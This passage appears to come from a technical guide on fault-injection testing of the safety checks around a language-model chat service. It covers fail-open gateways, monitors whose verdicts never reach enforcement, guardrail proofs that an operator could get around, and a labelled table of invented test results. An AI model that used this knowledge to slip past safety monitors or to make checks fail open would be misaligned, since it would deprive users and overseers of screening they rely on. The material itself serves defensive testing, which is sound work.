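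Joining the records misses one case, in which the classifier has crashed but the web server around it still logs and returns "allow" for every text, so all the records agree. A few probes reveal this fault at once, because they test whether the check can still block. The tester still needs the joined records to count the ordinary requests that went without the check.

### Seeing the content and acting on it

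A probe that gets through does not show where the screening failed, because the check may never have received the text, or it may have recognised the probe and had its result ignored. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) tests for these two failures separately. The paper uses "monitor" for any component that reads an application's state and can affect a safety decision, which includes the safety checks described here.

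Liao started from public repairs to open-source frameworks for building language-model applications and agents. For each repair, Liao ran the same harmless marker through the versions just before and after it. The test checked whether the marker reached the monitor and, where the monitor could trigger an action, whether the intended action followed. A case counted only if the older version kept running despite failing one of these checks and the repaired version passed it.

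In NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for adding safety checks, a pattern detector found the marker and returned `is_match=true`. The framework still delivered the output, because nothing connected a positive match to the decision to block. A log of the detector's results would have shown no sign of this failure.

Liao confirmed 18 such cases across 11 groups of projects. In 14 of them, the failure affected a point where the framework enforces something, such as blocking an output or pausing a tool call. Three affected the evidence given to a verifier or a safety prompt, and one affected only what an observer could see. Sorted by what broke first, the cases fall into four groups:

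- In five, the content sat in a part of the request or trace that the monitor did not read.
- In five, the monitor's result never reached the action it should have triggered.
- In four, two descriptions of the same event disagreed and the monitor used the wrong one.
- In four, the framework handled a kind of input, such as images or live streams, that the monitor did not cover.

Liao also compared this method with simpler tests on five of the cases. Ordinary functional tests passed in all five, and checking only whether the marker reached the monitor was not enough in two. The marker's position was essential because if a tester puts it in every field of a request, the monitor will detect it in an old field and the broken version will pass.

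Liao found the 18 cases by searching for repairs that looked relevant, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. A random batch of 55 merged code changes contained no confirmed case, and a later review of 300 recent proposed changes found one. Liao also excluded versions that crashed or failed closed, so the cases can't show how often frameworks fail in these safer ways. Eight of the 18 involve newly supported kinds of input, and some developers would call these missing features rather than broken checks.

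These failures occurred while the software was running normally, without any fault injection. In a fault-injection test, they would appear in the control run as a probe that gets through before the tester has broken anything. The tester could then work out which part to repair from a record of what the check received and what the gateway did.

### Hardware proof that a guardrail ran

Everything so far relies on the operator's records, which an outside user can't inspect and a dishonest operator could alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use trusted hardware to give users evidence they can check themselves. The guardrail runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else. The proof works in four steps:

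1. The operator publishes the guardrail and the program around it, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent.
2. When this program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code, called the measurement. The operator's private agent loads afterwards and stays secret.
3. For each response, the program computes a hash of the user's input and the response. The hardware puts this and the measurement into a document and signs it.
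4. The user computes both hashes from the published code and the conversation, and checks them and the signature.

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. Verification detected all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed document and all 100 changes to the response. Running in the isolated environment made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25 to 38 percent slower, and producing each signed document added about 100 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the same agent.

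A valid document proves which program produced the response if the user trusts the hardware supplier (Amazon in this case) and the program has no flaw that lets the private agent bypass the guardrail. It doesn't prove that the response is safe, and Jin and colleagues warn against presenting it that way. Llama Guard 3 found only 54 percent of the unsafe texts in the test data, and a dishonest operator can study the published guardrail and craft responses that get past it.

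The proof also does not rule out a guardrail that fails open. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, and the measured program called it over the network, so the call could time out. If the program's error handler delivers the answer after a timeout, the hardware will sign a valid document for an unscreened response, because the published code did run as written. A user who wants to check for this has to read the error handler or test a copy of the program with the guard model disconnected. The operator could make that unnecessary by including the guard model's verdict in the signed data, so that the user could reject any response whose document has no "allow".

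## Planning and running the tests without exposing users

A count of unscreened requests becomes a test result only if someone has written down beforehand what the service should do. Suppose the operator of the example chat service has decided that both checks should fail closed. The expected results are then:

- If the input check gives no valid verdict, the gateway does not forward the prompt to the main model.
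- If the output check gives no valid verdict, no part of the answer reaches the user.
- In both cases the user sees a message to try again later, an alert reaches the on-call engineer within one minute, and normal screening resumes within one minute of the check's return.

A measurement can disprove each of these statements, unlike "the service handles a lost check gracefully". Some faults need an additional statement. After a connection reset, the gateway may retry once and deliver the answer if the retry returns an "allow". After a delay of 220 milliseconds, it must discard the late verdict so that no other request can pick it up. If the credentials have expired, the alert must include that fact, because retrying won't help.

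*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, has a written failure policy that could serve as a template. The policy lists the conditions that cause rejection, including missing fields, stale state and exceptions in the policy checker, and the authorization gate returns a reason code with each rejection. The policy also forbids the controller from carrying out the model's raw action if the gate has crashed. A few emergency actions, such as stopping the robot, can be authorized in advance so that they don't depend on the gate. A chat service could similarly keep a fixed message with emergency phone numbers, which needs no check because no model writes it.

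### Deriving the statements from hazards

Teams that write expected results from memory tend to cover the failures they have already seen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to identify possible failures. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that it covers accidents caused by component failures and those caused by unsafe interactions between components. For example, if a verdict arrives after 220 milliseconds, the user may get an unscreened answer even though the check judged the text correctly and the gateway followed its code.

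Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four steps: define the losses and hazards, model which parts of the system control which others, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to a loss. A control action is a command from a controller, and it can be unsafe in four ways. In the example service, the gateway is the controller and delivering text to the user is the control action:

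| How the action is unsafe | In the example service | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The gateway withholds an answer that both checks allowed | It shall deliver an answer when both checks have allowed the request |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The gateway delivers an answer without both verdicts | It shall not deliver an answer without an "allow" from each check |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The gateway sends text before the verdict on it | It shall hold each piece of text until its verdict arrives |
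| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The gateway keeps streaming after the output check has gone silent | It shall stop the stream when a verdict is missing |

The first requirement matters because a gateway that refused everything would satisfy the other three.

Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a presentation by the engineer Yury Niño at an MIT workshop, connects this analysis to fault injection. (STPA is based on the STAMP accident model.) For each critical unsafe control action, the tester writes a hypothesis, a set-up, a success criterion and a failure state, then runs the experiment in a pre-production environment. Niño applies the method to a banking agent that receives customers' messages through an integration layer with filters.

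One hazard is that the connection to the bank's systems is slow, so the integration layer times out while the agent still tries to commit the transaction. To test this, the engineers delay calls to the bank by five seconds and send many requests at once. However, the failure state in the presentation is a timeout reported to the user while the bank does not process the transaction, whereas the hazard was closer to a transaction that goes through after the timeout. Only the success criterion might catch that case, and it is vague, requiring that everything work well in both the agent's logs and the bank's systems. A team that uses the method should compare each finished statement with the hazard it came from.

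The presentation reports no measured results, and none of its three experiments disables the filters. Two of them test the agent's judgment rather than the effect of a missing check. They examine whether the agent resists a malicious prompt and whether it mistakes a customer's conditional remark for an order.

### The run plan

The example service can deliver an answer in one piece or stream it. The team picks eight faults that apply to both checks and both delivery modes: connection refused, connection reset, a delay of 220 milliseconds, a hang, a 503 error, expired credentials, an empty body and a malformed body. Testing each fault separately on each check in each mode takes 32 runs. The team also kills the shared gateway in each mode, once before a request arrives and once while the gateway is handling an answer, which adds four runs.

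The other five faults on the earlier list get separate tests. Constant verdicts and the 180-millisecond delay have different expected results because the gateway receives a well-formed verdict in time. A mid-stream crash applies only to streamed output, and a cut-off body is easiest to produce in a unit test.

Testers can find some problems before the first run by listing every time limit and retry setting along the serving path. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes Monocle, a Netflix tool that displays these settings side by side. One of its warnings is about a wrapper that gives up after 1,000 milliseconds, although the client inside it may wait 4,000. Netflix found several such mismatches without injecting any faults.

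The team works on a staging copy of the service with an echo server in place of the main model. In each run, it sends 100 requests before the fault, 100 during it and 100 after, half of them probe items and half harmless questions. At about five minutes a run, the 36 runs take three hours. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) presents ChaosEater, an automated tool built from language models, which divides its experiments into the same three phases.

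The requests sent before the fault are the control, and protections can often fail on those too. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, agents lost a required protection in 84 of 251 runs (33 percent) without an injected fault, and in 49 percent of the runs where the researchers targeted the protection service.

The team keeps the circuit breaker off during the 32 runs, because it would otherwise stop most requests from reaching the fault, and tests the breaker separately. The team also stores the schedule of faults and requests, as Pandey and Singh did for their two proxies, so that a retest repeats the same conditions.

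### Results, repair and retest

**The results in this table are invented.** They show what a first round in staging might look like.

| Fault | Input check, one piece | Input check, streamed | Output check, one piece | Output check, streamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection refused | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Connection reset | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Delay of 220 ms | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fails open** |
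| Hang | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fails open** |
| 503 error | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Expired credentials | No alert | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Empty body | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Malformed body | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The reset runs are inconclusive because the client library opened a new connection, which the injector did not reset, and got a verdict over it. The gateway behaved as specified, but its error handler never ran. The team changes the injector to reset every connection and repeats the four runs, which then pass.

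With expired credentials, the gateway refused every request, but nobody received an alert. The alert counted only timeouts and server errors, so it missed the 401 errors. The team changed it to count all requests without a valid verdict, whatever the cause.

The surprise is in the last column. When the output check is slow or hangs, the gateway refuses to deliver an answer in one piece but streams the same answer in full, including the probes. The gateway's own log lists these streamed requests as refused, and only the text that the test client received shows that they were not. The team finds the cause in the streaming code:

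```
for each segment of the answer:
    try:
        verdict = call_output_check(segment)
    except timeout:
        verdict = "recheck at end"
    if verdict == "block":
        stop and show refusal
    send segment to the user
call_output_check(whole answer)
```

The developer didn't want the text to pause whenever one verdict was late, so the code sends the segment and relies on the final check. If every verdict is late, the user has read the whole answer by the time the final check runs. That check times out too, and the gateway's general error handler then adds an error message and logs a refusal. The other faults raise different exceptions, which go straight to the general handler and stop the answer in time. As with STORM, a test that only refused connections would have missed the problem.

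Commercial products also have separate code for streamed answers. Cisco's documentation for AI Defense describes a proxy that scans text mid-stream, holds back streamed tool calls until it has inspected them, and inspects the complete text at the end. In one version of LiteLLM, guardrails that an operator had configured for a particular model screened streamed answers but not answers delivered in one piece.

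In the repair, the gateway sends a segment only after an "allow" and otherwise stops:

```
for each segment of the answer:
    try:
        verdict = call_output_check(segment)
    except any error:
        stop and show "try again later"
    if verdict == "allow":
        send segment to the user
    else:
        stop and show refusal
```

The repair includes an explicit message. A LiteLLM user reported that when one type of guardrail blocked a streamed answer, the stream ended without an error message, so the receiving program could not tell a block from a crash.

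The repair causes some answers to end early. If each call has a 0.02 percent chance of being late, an answer of 20 segments has a 0.4 percent chance of ending early, or about 40,000 answers a day if the service streams all 10 million. Retrying once per segment would prevent most early endings caused by isolated late calls, but it would add load when the check is already slow.

The team then repeats all 32 runs, not only the two that failed. LiteLLM's first fix for its bug covered only the guardrails that run before the model call, so the developers needed a second fix for those that run after it.

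ChaosEater automates this loop of repair and retest for systems that run on Kubernetes. Kikuta and colleagues tried it on two systems, at a cost of $0.21 and $0.84. ChaosEater writes its own test scripts, and one example checks that a page returns the success code and that 95 percent of replies arrive within 500 milliseconds. As with Netflix's steady state, the unsafe gateway would pass such a test and the safe one would fail it. ChaosEater cannot rewrite an error handler because it changes only Kubernetes configuration files. But a similar tool with access to the code might "repair" a safe gateway by making it fail open, so a person has to write the expected results.

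### What unit tests, staging and production each add

Unit tests run on every code change, so they catch a faulty handler before release. Meiklejohn's doctoral thesis, *Resilient Microservice Applications, by Design, and without the Chaos* (2024), gives three reasons for not relying on production experiments alone. Production experiments find a defect only after it is live. Engineers design most of them by hand, which takes too much work when one user request can trigger 100 or more internal calls. And general health measurements can't replace explicit statements about what the application should do.

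Meiklejohn developed a fault-injection method with a food-delivery company that runs more than 500 services, and found previously unknown bugs there before the code reached customers. In the final version of the method, a developer has to state when an injected fault should have no visible effect. If an AI service fails open when its output check is lost, the developer would have to write that the answer should stay the same without the check, and a reviewer would probably object.

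A staging copy adds the real client library with its timers, the network, and traffic from many users at once. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug that appeared only with many simultaneous requests. Two requests in the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote it back, so the second erased the first one's turn. Every request returned a success code, and latency and error rates looked normal. An input check that judges each prompt in the context of the conversation would then return a valid verdict on incomplete text. A stress test exposed the bug, so a staging copy can catch such problems, but only when it handles many requests at once.

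Tests in staging miss failures caused by anything that differs in production. In the invented campaign, the four runs that kill the gateway pass in staging. In production, the app still has an old fallback address that leads directly to the main model, and nobody copied that setting into staging. When the team kills a gateway in production, the main model answers the test requests without any screening. Real keys, firewall rules, regional settings and suppliers' current error formats can also differ between staging and production.

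### Disabling a check in production

Netflix's engineers prefer to test on live traffic. Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* that nothing else gives the same confidence. Live testing is riskier for a safety service, because a user may receive dangerous instructions if a check fails, while a Netflix viewer loses only a few seconds if the bookmark service fails.

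The risk of harmful answers reaching users can be estimated from an example experiment on Netflix's Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP). The experiment diverts 0.3 percent of traffic for 30 minutes, half to a control group and half to a group exposed to the fault. In the example chat service, the fault group would make about 310 requests. If the output check would normally block one answer in 5,000 and the gateway fails open, about one experiment in 16 would deliver a harmful answer. With 1 percent of users in the fault group, the size used in the later ChAP paper, five experiments would deliver about two harmful answers.

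ChAP is therefore not a precedent for disabling a critical check. Its purpose is to show that Netflix survives the loss of services it can do without. Monocle also generates ChAP experiments automatically, and it skips a dependency if its callers have no fallback or if its failure is known to reduce the number of videos started. A check that fails closed stops answers, so the same rule would exclude it. ChAP is a precedent for limiting scope, and Basiri and colleagues describe how it does so:

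- ChAP starts two small copies of the service under test, one for each group. The server at Netflix's front door picks users at random and tags their requests.
- Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 and 5.
- All experiments together may affect at most 5 percent of the traffic in any region.
- No experiment runs while Netflix is moving traffic out of a region that has problems.
- ChAP stops an experiment early if it detects too much harm to customers.

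Netflix's ordinary monitoring data was about five minutes old, so its engineers built a separate feed that updates every second. If a fault in the example service leaked from the test group to all users and the gateway failed open, about 34,800 requests would go unscreened in five minutes, roughly seven of them with harmful answers. Stopping the test after five seconds would leave 580 requests unscreened, with a one-in-nine chance of a single harmful answer. *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter in an O'Reilly book on chaos engineering, reports that cascading failures spread some experiments beyond the intended users and that the engineers had to make emergency stops.

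**Tagged synthetic requests.** The simplest protection is to keep real users out of the experiment. In *Request Disruption at LinkedIn*, Strzalkowski describes using a cookie or header to trigger a fault for a single request. The injection code sits at the end of the calling program's filter chain, so the engineer who set the cookie sees the failure and the service being called is unaffected. Strzalkowski shows a basic version in about 20 lines of code.

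Anyone who learned the tag could switch off the safety check for their own requests, so the gateway should accept it only when it is signed and comes from a test account, and remove it from all other traffic. The injector should also mark its fake replies so that nobody later mistakes the test for an outage. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* marks them with a header.

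In the example service, the team combines the tag with ChAP's separate copies. It starts an extra gateway with the production settings, routes only tagged requests to it, and breaks that gateway's connection to the checks. The requests contain probes and harmless questions, so an unscreened answer hurts nobody. Six runs are enough at this stage. Four make a check hang, covering each check in each delivery mode. The other two kill the gateway, once in each mode, and reveal the fallback address.

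**Mirrored traffic.** Synthetic requests are less varied than real ones, so the operator can copy some real prompts to a second serving path with a broken check. Users get their answers from the normal path, and the operator discards the answers from the second. Copying 1 percent of traffic for half an hour provides about 2,100 prompts in the languages, lengths and formats people use. The main model has to answer these prompts twice, and the copies must not write to users' conversation histories or call tools that act on the world. The operator also needs permission to use the prompts this way.

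Matching every answer with its verdict helps most with rare kinds of request. Basiri and colleagues found that a fault affecting only one brand of television may not show in the total number of videos started. Matching can find even a single unscreened request, provided the sample contains one.

Netflix had to raise the error threshold at which its experiments stop automatically considerably, because one malfunctioning device could trigger a stop. A service that should fail closed can use a threshold of one, so that the experiment ends if any untagged request gets an answer without a verdict. The injected fault should also expire by itself after a few minutes, in case the program that controls the experiment crashes.

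The team leaves the output check on while it breaks the input check. To test the output check, the team can put a temporary copy of it between the test gateway and the outside world. The copy doesn't affect the result, because the team can still see in the gateway's records whether the gateway released the text without a verdict. Tests that disable both checks at once belong in staging.

With these protections, an operator seldom has a good reason to remove a check for randomly chosen users. Such an experiment could add little beyond showing how a fault affects the whole service under full load, and the operator can learn most of that from a load test in staging.

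Some organisations aren't ready for the production stage. In LaunchDarkly's *Testing in Production the Netflix Way*, a Netflix engineer advises companies that find testing in production frightening to work out why, since they may lack good safety measures or monitoring. An operator that can't yet match answers with verdicts should fix that before moving to this stage.

### Recovery, rescreening and the on-call engineer

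The last 100 requests of each run test recovery. The fault is gone by then, so a verdict should again block each probe, and harmless questions should be answered. Some damage appears only after several faults. Pandey and Singh describe a gateway that counts the calls in progress to enforce a rate limit. When a provider failed, the error path skipped the line that lowers the count, so the count stayed too high and the gateway eventually refused every request. To find such leaks, the team can repeat a fault 20 times before testing recovery.

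If some requests go unscreened, whether in a real outage or because the operator chose to fail open, the operator can run the check on them afterwards. The operator can then remove harmful answers from conversation histories, review the accounts involved, and count how many harmful answers got through. This requires the gateway to store the text, which privacy rules may limit.

Rescreening also needs capacity. An hour's outage at average traffic leaves about 417,000 requests to rescreen. Two copies of the check must handle new traffic and keep enough spare capacity that fewer than one verdict in a thousand is late. That leaves capacity for about 14 backlogged requests a second, so clearing the backlog would take more than eight hours. A third copy working only on the backlog would clear it in about 70 minutes. The team can test rescreening by including a few probes among the unscreened requests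 and checking whether they are flagged.

On-call staff can undo a correct design by switching off the check. This is the quickest way to end complaints when the example service fails closed and rejects about 7,000 requests a minute. Niño's presentation also describes Disaster Recovery Testing, the company-wide drills Google has run since 2006. The drills test people, processes and response tools as well as software, and sometimes exclude staff with special knowledge.

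In a drill for the example service, the on-call engineer would get a real alert from a tagged production run and respond without help from whoever built the gateway. The engineer might be expected to acknowledge the alert within five minutes, identify the lost check within fifteen, and not set the gateway to fail open without the approval the policy requires.

### When to run the tests again

A result applies to the code and settings that the team tested. The following changes should trigger new runs:

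- **Gateway code.** Every change triggers the unit tests, and a change to error handling, retries or streaming triggers all 36 runs in staging.
- **Client library or service mesh.** A new version may change default time limits or the names of exceptions, so all 36 runs are necessary.
- **Guard model or timeout.** A slower model or a different limit calls for the delay and hang runs and a new load test.
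- **Supplier's policy or reply format.** The team repeats the runs with errors, empty bodies and malformed bodies.
- **New routes.** Image uploads, tools, another region or a second model provider each add runs to the plan.
- **Production settings.** New keys, network rules or fallback addresses call for the six production runs.
- **Incidents.** The team adds a run that reproduces the fault.

Basiri and colleagues report a Netflix experiment in which a service returned errors and the rest of the system coped well. In a later incident, none of that service's machines appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The experiment had not covered this failure because the tool could inject only one kind of error at each point.

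Fixed values in a test plan also go out of date. If someone raises the gateway's limit from 200 to 500 milliseconds, the 220-millisecond delay no longer causes a timeout, and the run passes without testing the timeout handler. Monocle instead calculates its delays from the current settings. It adds 5 percent to the longest configured timeout, which would give the example service a delay of 210 milliseconds before the change and 525 after it.

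Suppliers may change a hosted check without telling anyone, so the team also needs to repeat its tests on a schedule. Monocle repeats an experiment after a set number of days, but it doesn't repeat a failed experiment until a person has looked at the result.

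## What the results allow one to infer

If the repaired gateway passes all 36 staging runs and all six production runs, the operator knows how the service responds to those faults. But the operator usually also wants to know how likely it is to respond correctly to the next real fault, and how many requests would go unscreened if it doesn't.

### Estimating coverage

Coverage is the probability that the system responds as specified, given that a fault has occurred. (This differs from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test runs.) Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, tested fault-tolerance mechanisms by injecting physical faults into prototypes. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, explain how to estimate coverage from such experiments. The tester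 runs n independent experiments, each time drawing a fault and a system activity at random, with the frequencies they have in real operation. If the system responds as specified in N of them, the estimated coverage is N/n.

Their example is Delta-4, a European project that built a fault-tolerant computer network. The researchers forced false signals onto the pins of chips in one of four computers and watched whether the others kept communicating correctly. In the final version, 18 of 4,019 activated faults led to a failure, which gives a coverage of 99.55 percent, with 95 percent confidence limits of 99.34 and 99.70. These limits correspond to failure rates of 0.66 and 0.30 percent of activated faults, a more than twofold difference. Under the researchers' more optimistic assumptions, the network would run between 800 and 4,000 times as long as a single computer before its first failure.

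The invented campaign ran each combination of fault, check and delivery mode once, instead of drawing faults at random from those that occur in practice. Before the repair, unscreened text reached the user in 2 of the 32 runs that broke a single check, which would mean a coverage of 94 percent if those combinations were equally common. Suppose instead that the service streams all its answers, and its logs show that 70 percent of the output check's real faults are late replies or hangs, the two faults that made the service fail open when streaming. Coverage for the output check would then be only 30 percent.

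A tester can correct for this by grouping the faults into classes and weighting each class by its frequency:

```
coverage = sum over fault classes of
           (share of real faults in the class)
           · (share of runs in the class that ended correctly)
```

Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, study how to calculate confidence limits for estimates of this kind.

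The weights have to be shares of the faults, not of the traffic. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that weighting by traffic gives the wrong coverage if the inputs that cause the most faults are also those the system handles worst. Suppose 90 percent of prompts are short, with 99 percent coverage, and 10 percent are long, with 50 percent coverage. Weighting by traffic gives about 94 percent. But long prompts take longer to judge, and if they account for 80 percent of the missing verdicts, the true coverage is about 60 percent.

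Counting faults also gives a different answer from counting requests. A day might have 2,000 isolated late verdicts and one ten-minute outage in which the check refuses every connection, affecting about 69,000 requests. A gateway that fails open only on late verdicts would handle one of the 2,001 faults correctly, but 97 percent of the affected requests. Counting requests is more useful for estimating how many go unscreened.

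Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, simulated memory errors in ordinary programs, using one run to represent each group of faults that were certain to have the same outcome. Counting each group once, instead of weighting it by its size, made the measured coverage wrong by 9 to 33 percentage points.

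They also argue against using coverage percentages to compare programs. When they added four instructions that do nothing to a tiny program, its coverage rose from 62.5 to 75 percent because a larger share of the possible faults was harmless. In a real program, a protection scheme raised coverage from 87 to 99 percent while the number of faults that caused a failure rose more than fivefold. A team testing a gateway could make the same mistake by adding 68 runs that stop the log store. There would then be 2 failures in 100 runs instead of 2 in 32, and apparent coverage would rise from 94 to 98 percent, although the gateway would be no safer.

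### What a clean record bounds

If each run has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability | Testing time at five minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
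| 32 | 8.9% | Under 3 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 5 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Over 10 days |

For large n the limit is close to 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. *A variance-reduction technique via fault-expansion for fault-coverage estimation* (Smith, Johnson and colleagues, 1997) calls estimating the coverage of extremely dependable systems a daunting task. One failed run raises the number of runs needed for a 1 percent limit from 299 to 473. If the team repairs the gateway after that failure, it has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested different code.

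The formula is easy to misuse because fault-injection runs are seldom independent. Popov and Strigini point out that a given fault and input normally produce the same outcome every time, either success or failure, and that a coverage between 0 and 1 comes from averaging over many such pairs. If a tester refuses the same connection for the same prompt 299 times, the first run usually determines the outcome of the other 298. In that case n must be 1, which gives an upper limit of 95 percent instead of 1 percent.

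Sending many probes during one fault creates the same problem. The 32 staging runs include 1,600 probes sent during a fault, but the probes in a run encounter the same fault and the same error handler, so the number of separate tests is closer to 32. Treating all 1,600 as independent would give an upper limit of 0.19 percent, which is too low.

Repeating a test helps when chance affects the outcome, for example when two threads race or a language model's output determines how the system responds to a failure. If a race lets text through in 1 percent of runs, there is a 95 percent chance that it will do so at least once in 299 runs.

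Even 299 independent runs put no limit on the failure probability for types of fault the team never injected. If a share s of real faults belongs to untested types, and L is the upper limit on the failure probability for tested types, the overall failure probability could be as high as s + (1 − s)L, though the operator rarely knows s. For example, if 299 clean runs put L at 1 percent and 10 percent of real faults are of untested types, the overall failure probability could be as high as 10.9 percent.

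The same caution applies when the traffic or the mixture of faults changes. Popov and Strigini consider it generally invalid to reuse a coverage estimate after such a change. The true coverage could in principle be anything from 0 to 1, and although they think the extremes unlikely, they want an argument for how large the error might be. In their example, the estimate should hold when a tester exposes a computer to stronger radiation of the same kind it meets in use, because faults become more frequent but their mixture stays the same. The nearest equivalent for a safety check is to replay faults from the operator's incident records in their original proportions.

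### Counting only activated faults

A test can't count as a success if the running code never reached the injected fault. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) studied OpenStack, an open-source platform for running clouds. They put one faulty function at a time into its computing or storage service, then had the platform start a virtual machine, attach a disk to it, and read and write data. Two language models wrote 79 of the faulty functions, and ProFIPy, a tool that applies fixed rules, produced the other 43. The researchers separately recorded whether each fault was activated, using software that tracks which lines of a program run.

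| | Language models | ProFIPy |
|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | 79 | 43 |
| Activated faults | 77 | 39 |
| Runs with an observable failure | 44 | 21 |
| Activated, but no failure observed | 33 | 18 |

Counting ProFIPy's four dormant faults as successes would raise the success rate from 46 percent (18 of 39 runs) to 51 percent (22 of 43). Even 46 percent may be too high, because the experiment couldn't distinguish whether a run without an observed failure meant that OpenStack tolerated the fault, that the test never used the affected behaviour, or that the altered code does the same as the original.

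The language models' faults were activated more often partly because of where they were in the code. On 37 functions that the two models and ProFIPy all altered, the models had 36 and 37 activated faults, close to ProFIPy's 34.

In 14 of the 65 failed runs, OpenStack reported success although the result was unusable or inconsistent. In one, it reported attaching a disk, and the researchers found the failure only when they tried to write to the disk and read the data back. A test based on OpenStack's replies would have counted those 14 runs as tolerated faults. Returning an answer without screening it is a similar kind of failure, so fault-injection tests based only on success codes will overestimate coverage.

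Activation also needs a definition. Schirmeier and colleagues consider the term too vague for comparing programs, since a program can read a corrupted value and then discard it. In a fail-open test, a fault can reasonably be counted as activated if the gateway had to decide without a valid verdict what to do with a request. If a retry obtains the verdict, the run tests the retry but not that decision.

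Suppose 32 runs pass, but the fault was not activated in four of them. Excluding those four runs raises the upper limit from 8.9 to 10.1 percent. If they were the only runs with a connection reset, the team has no evidence about resets, which matters more than the small change in the limit.

### Passes that depend on the environment

When a fault is activated and the outcome is still correct, the reason may be something other than the tested code. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) measured how often this happens in code that language models write. Ten models produced 9,100 solutions to 24 everyday programming tasks, such as refunding an order. The researchers' test program crashed each working solution just before it changed a database, wrote a file or sent an email. The test program then reran the solution, as an operator would, and inspected the data.

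The program did this in two modes of sqlite3, Python's built-in database library. In the default mode, the library automatically opens a transaction, which saves a group of changes together or not at all. In autocommit mode, it saves each change immediately unless the code opens a transaction. Suppose a refund function credits the customer, then crashes before marking the order as refunded. The library discards the credit in the default mode, so the second run leaves the customer with one refund, but it keeps the credit in autocommit mode, so the second run refunds the customer a second time.

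None of 1,092 working database solutions left the data half-updated in the default mode. In autocommit mode, 54 percent of them did, ranging from 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77 percent for Qwen3-Coder-30B. They all still worked in autocommit mode when nothing crashed, so an ordinary test would not have found the problem.

The 95 percent interval for the 54 percent figure runs from 41 to 66. The researchers resampled whole tasks to calculate it because solutions to the same task resemble each other. Treating the 1,092 solutions as independent would have given roughly 51 to 57. Repeating all 202,401 crash scenarios reproduced every outcome exactly, which is good evidence that the test program is reliable but does not add independent cases.

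These percentages describe one library setting and one set of tasks, so they don't indicate how many gateways pass by accident. But a gateway can depend on its environment in the same way. If its code sets no time limit for a check, but the client library happens to time out after five seconds, the gateway passes a test that makes the check hang. It would fail the same test if somebody switched to a library with no timeout.

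Mahmud and colleagues recommend repeating the test under a configuration that tolerates fewer faults. For the gateway, the team could remove the library's default time limit, then separately switch off retries in the service mesh. If a run fails after one of these changes, the original pass is still valid for the original configuration, but the operator knows which setting the pass depends on and has to keep it.

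Before each campaign, the researchers also required their test program to classify 58 reference solutions correctly, including 22 unsafe ones. A gateway team can check its own campaign in a similar way by running it on a copy of the gateway altered to fail open. If that copy passes, the campaign's other passes are not evidence of safety.

### From coverage to unscreened requests

Arlat and colleagues combine coverage with the rate at which faults occur, because coverage alone doesn't tell anyone how often the system will fail. For a service that should fail closed, with coverage counted by requests, the calculation is:

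```
unscreened requests a day = requests a day
                            · share without a valid verdict
                            · (1 − coverage)
```

At 99.9 percent availability, an average of 10,000 of the example service's 10 million daily requests get no verdict from a check. If the service always fails open, its coverage is zero and all 10,000 go unscreened. Coverage of at least 95 percent would reduce that number to at most 500, and coverage of at least 99 percent would reduce it to at most 100.

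The daily average may not resemble any actual day. If the year's 8.8 hours of downtime come in a single outage, about 3.65 million requests go unscreened during that outage and none during the rest of the year.

Using the average also means assuming that outages are no more likely at busy times than at quiet ones. Downtime of 0.1 percent is 86 seconds a day. If those seconds fall when the service receives 240 requests a second, instead of the average 116, nearly 21,000 requests go unscreened.

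The earlier estimate that failing open delivers about two harmful answers a day rests on another assumption, that outages are unrelated to harmful traffic. A factor r removes that assumption:

```
harmful answers delivered a day = 10,000,000 · 0.001 · (1/5,000) · r = 2r
```

Here r is the share of harmful answers during outages divided by the usual share, one in 5,000. If outages are unrelated to harmful traffic, r is 1. If harmful requests are ten times as common during outages, r is 10 and the service delivers 20 harmful answers a day. Users who notice the filter is down can raise r, and so can an attacker who overloads the check.

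Fault injection can't measure r, because the tester chooses both the fault and the prompts. The operator can estimate r by rescreening the requests from past outages and comparing the share of blocked answers with the usual share. An estimate from accidental outages may be far too low for outages that an attacker causes.

### Losing both checks at once

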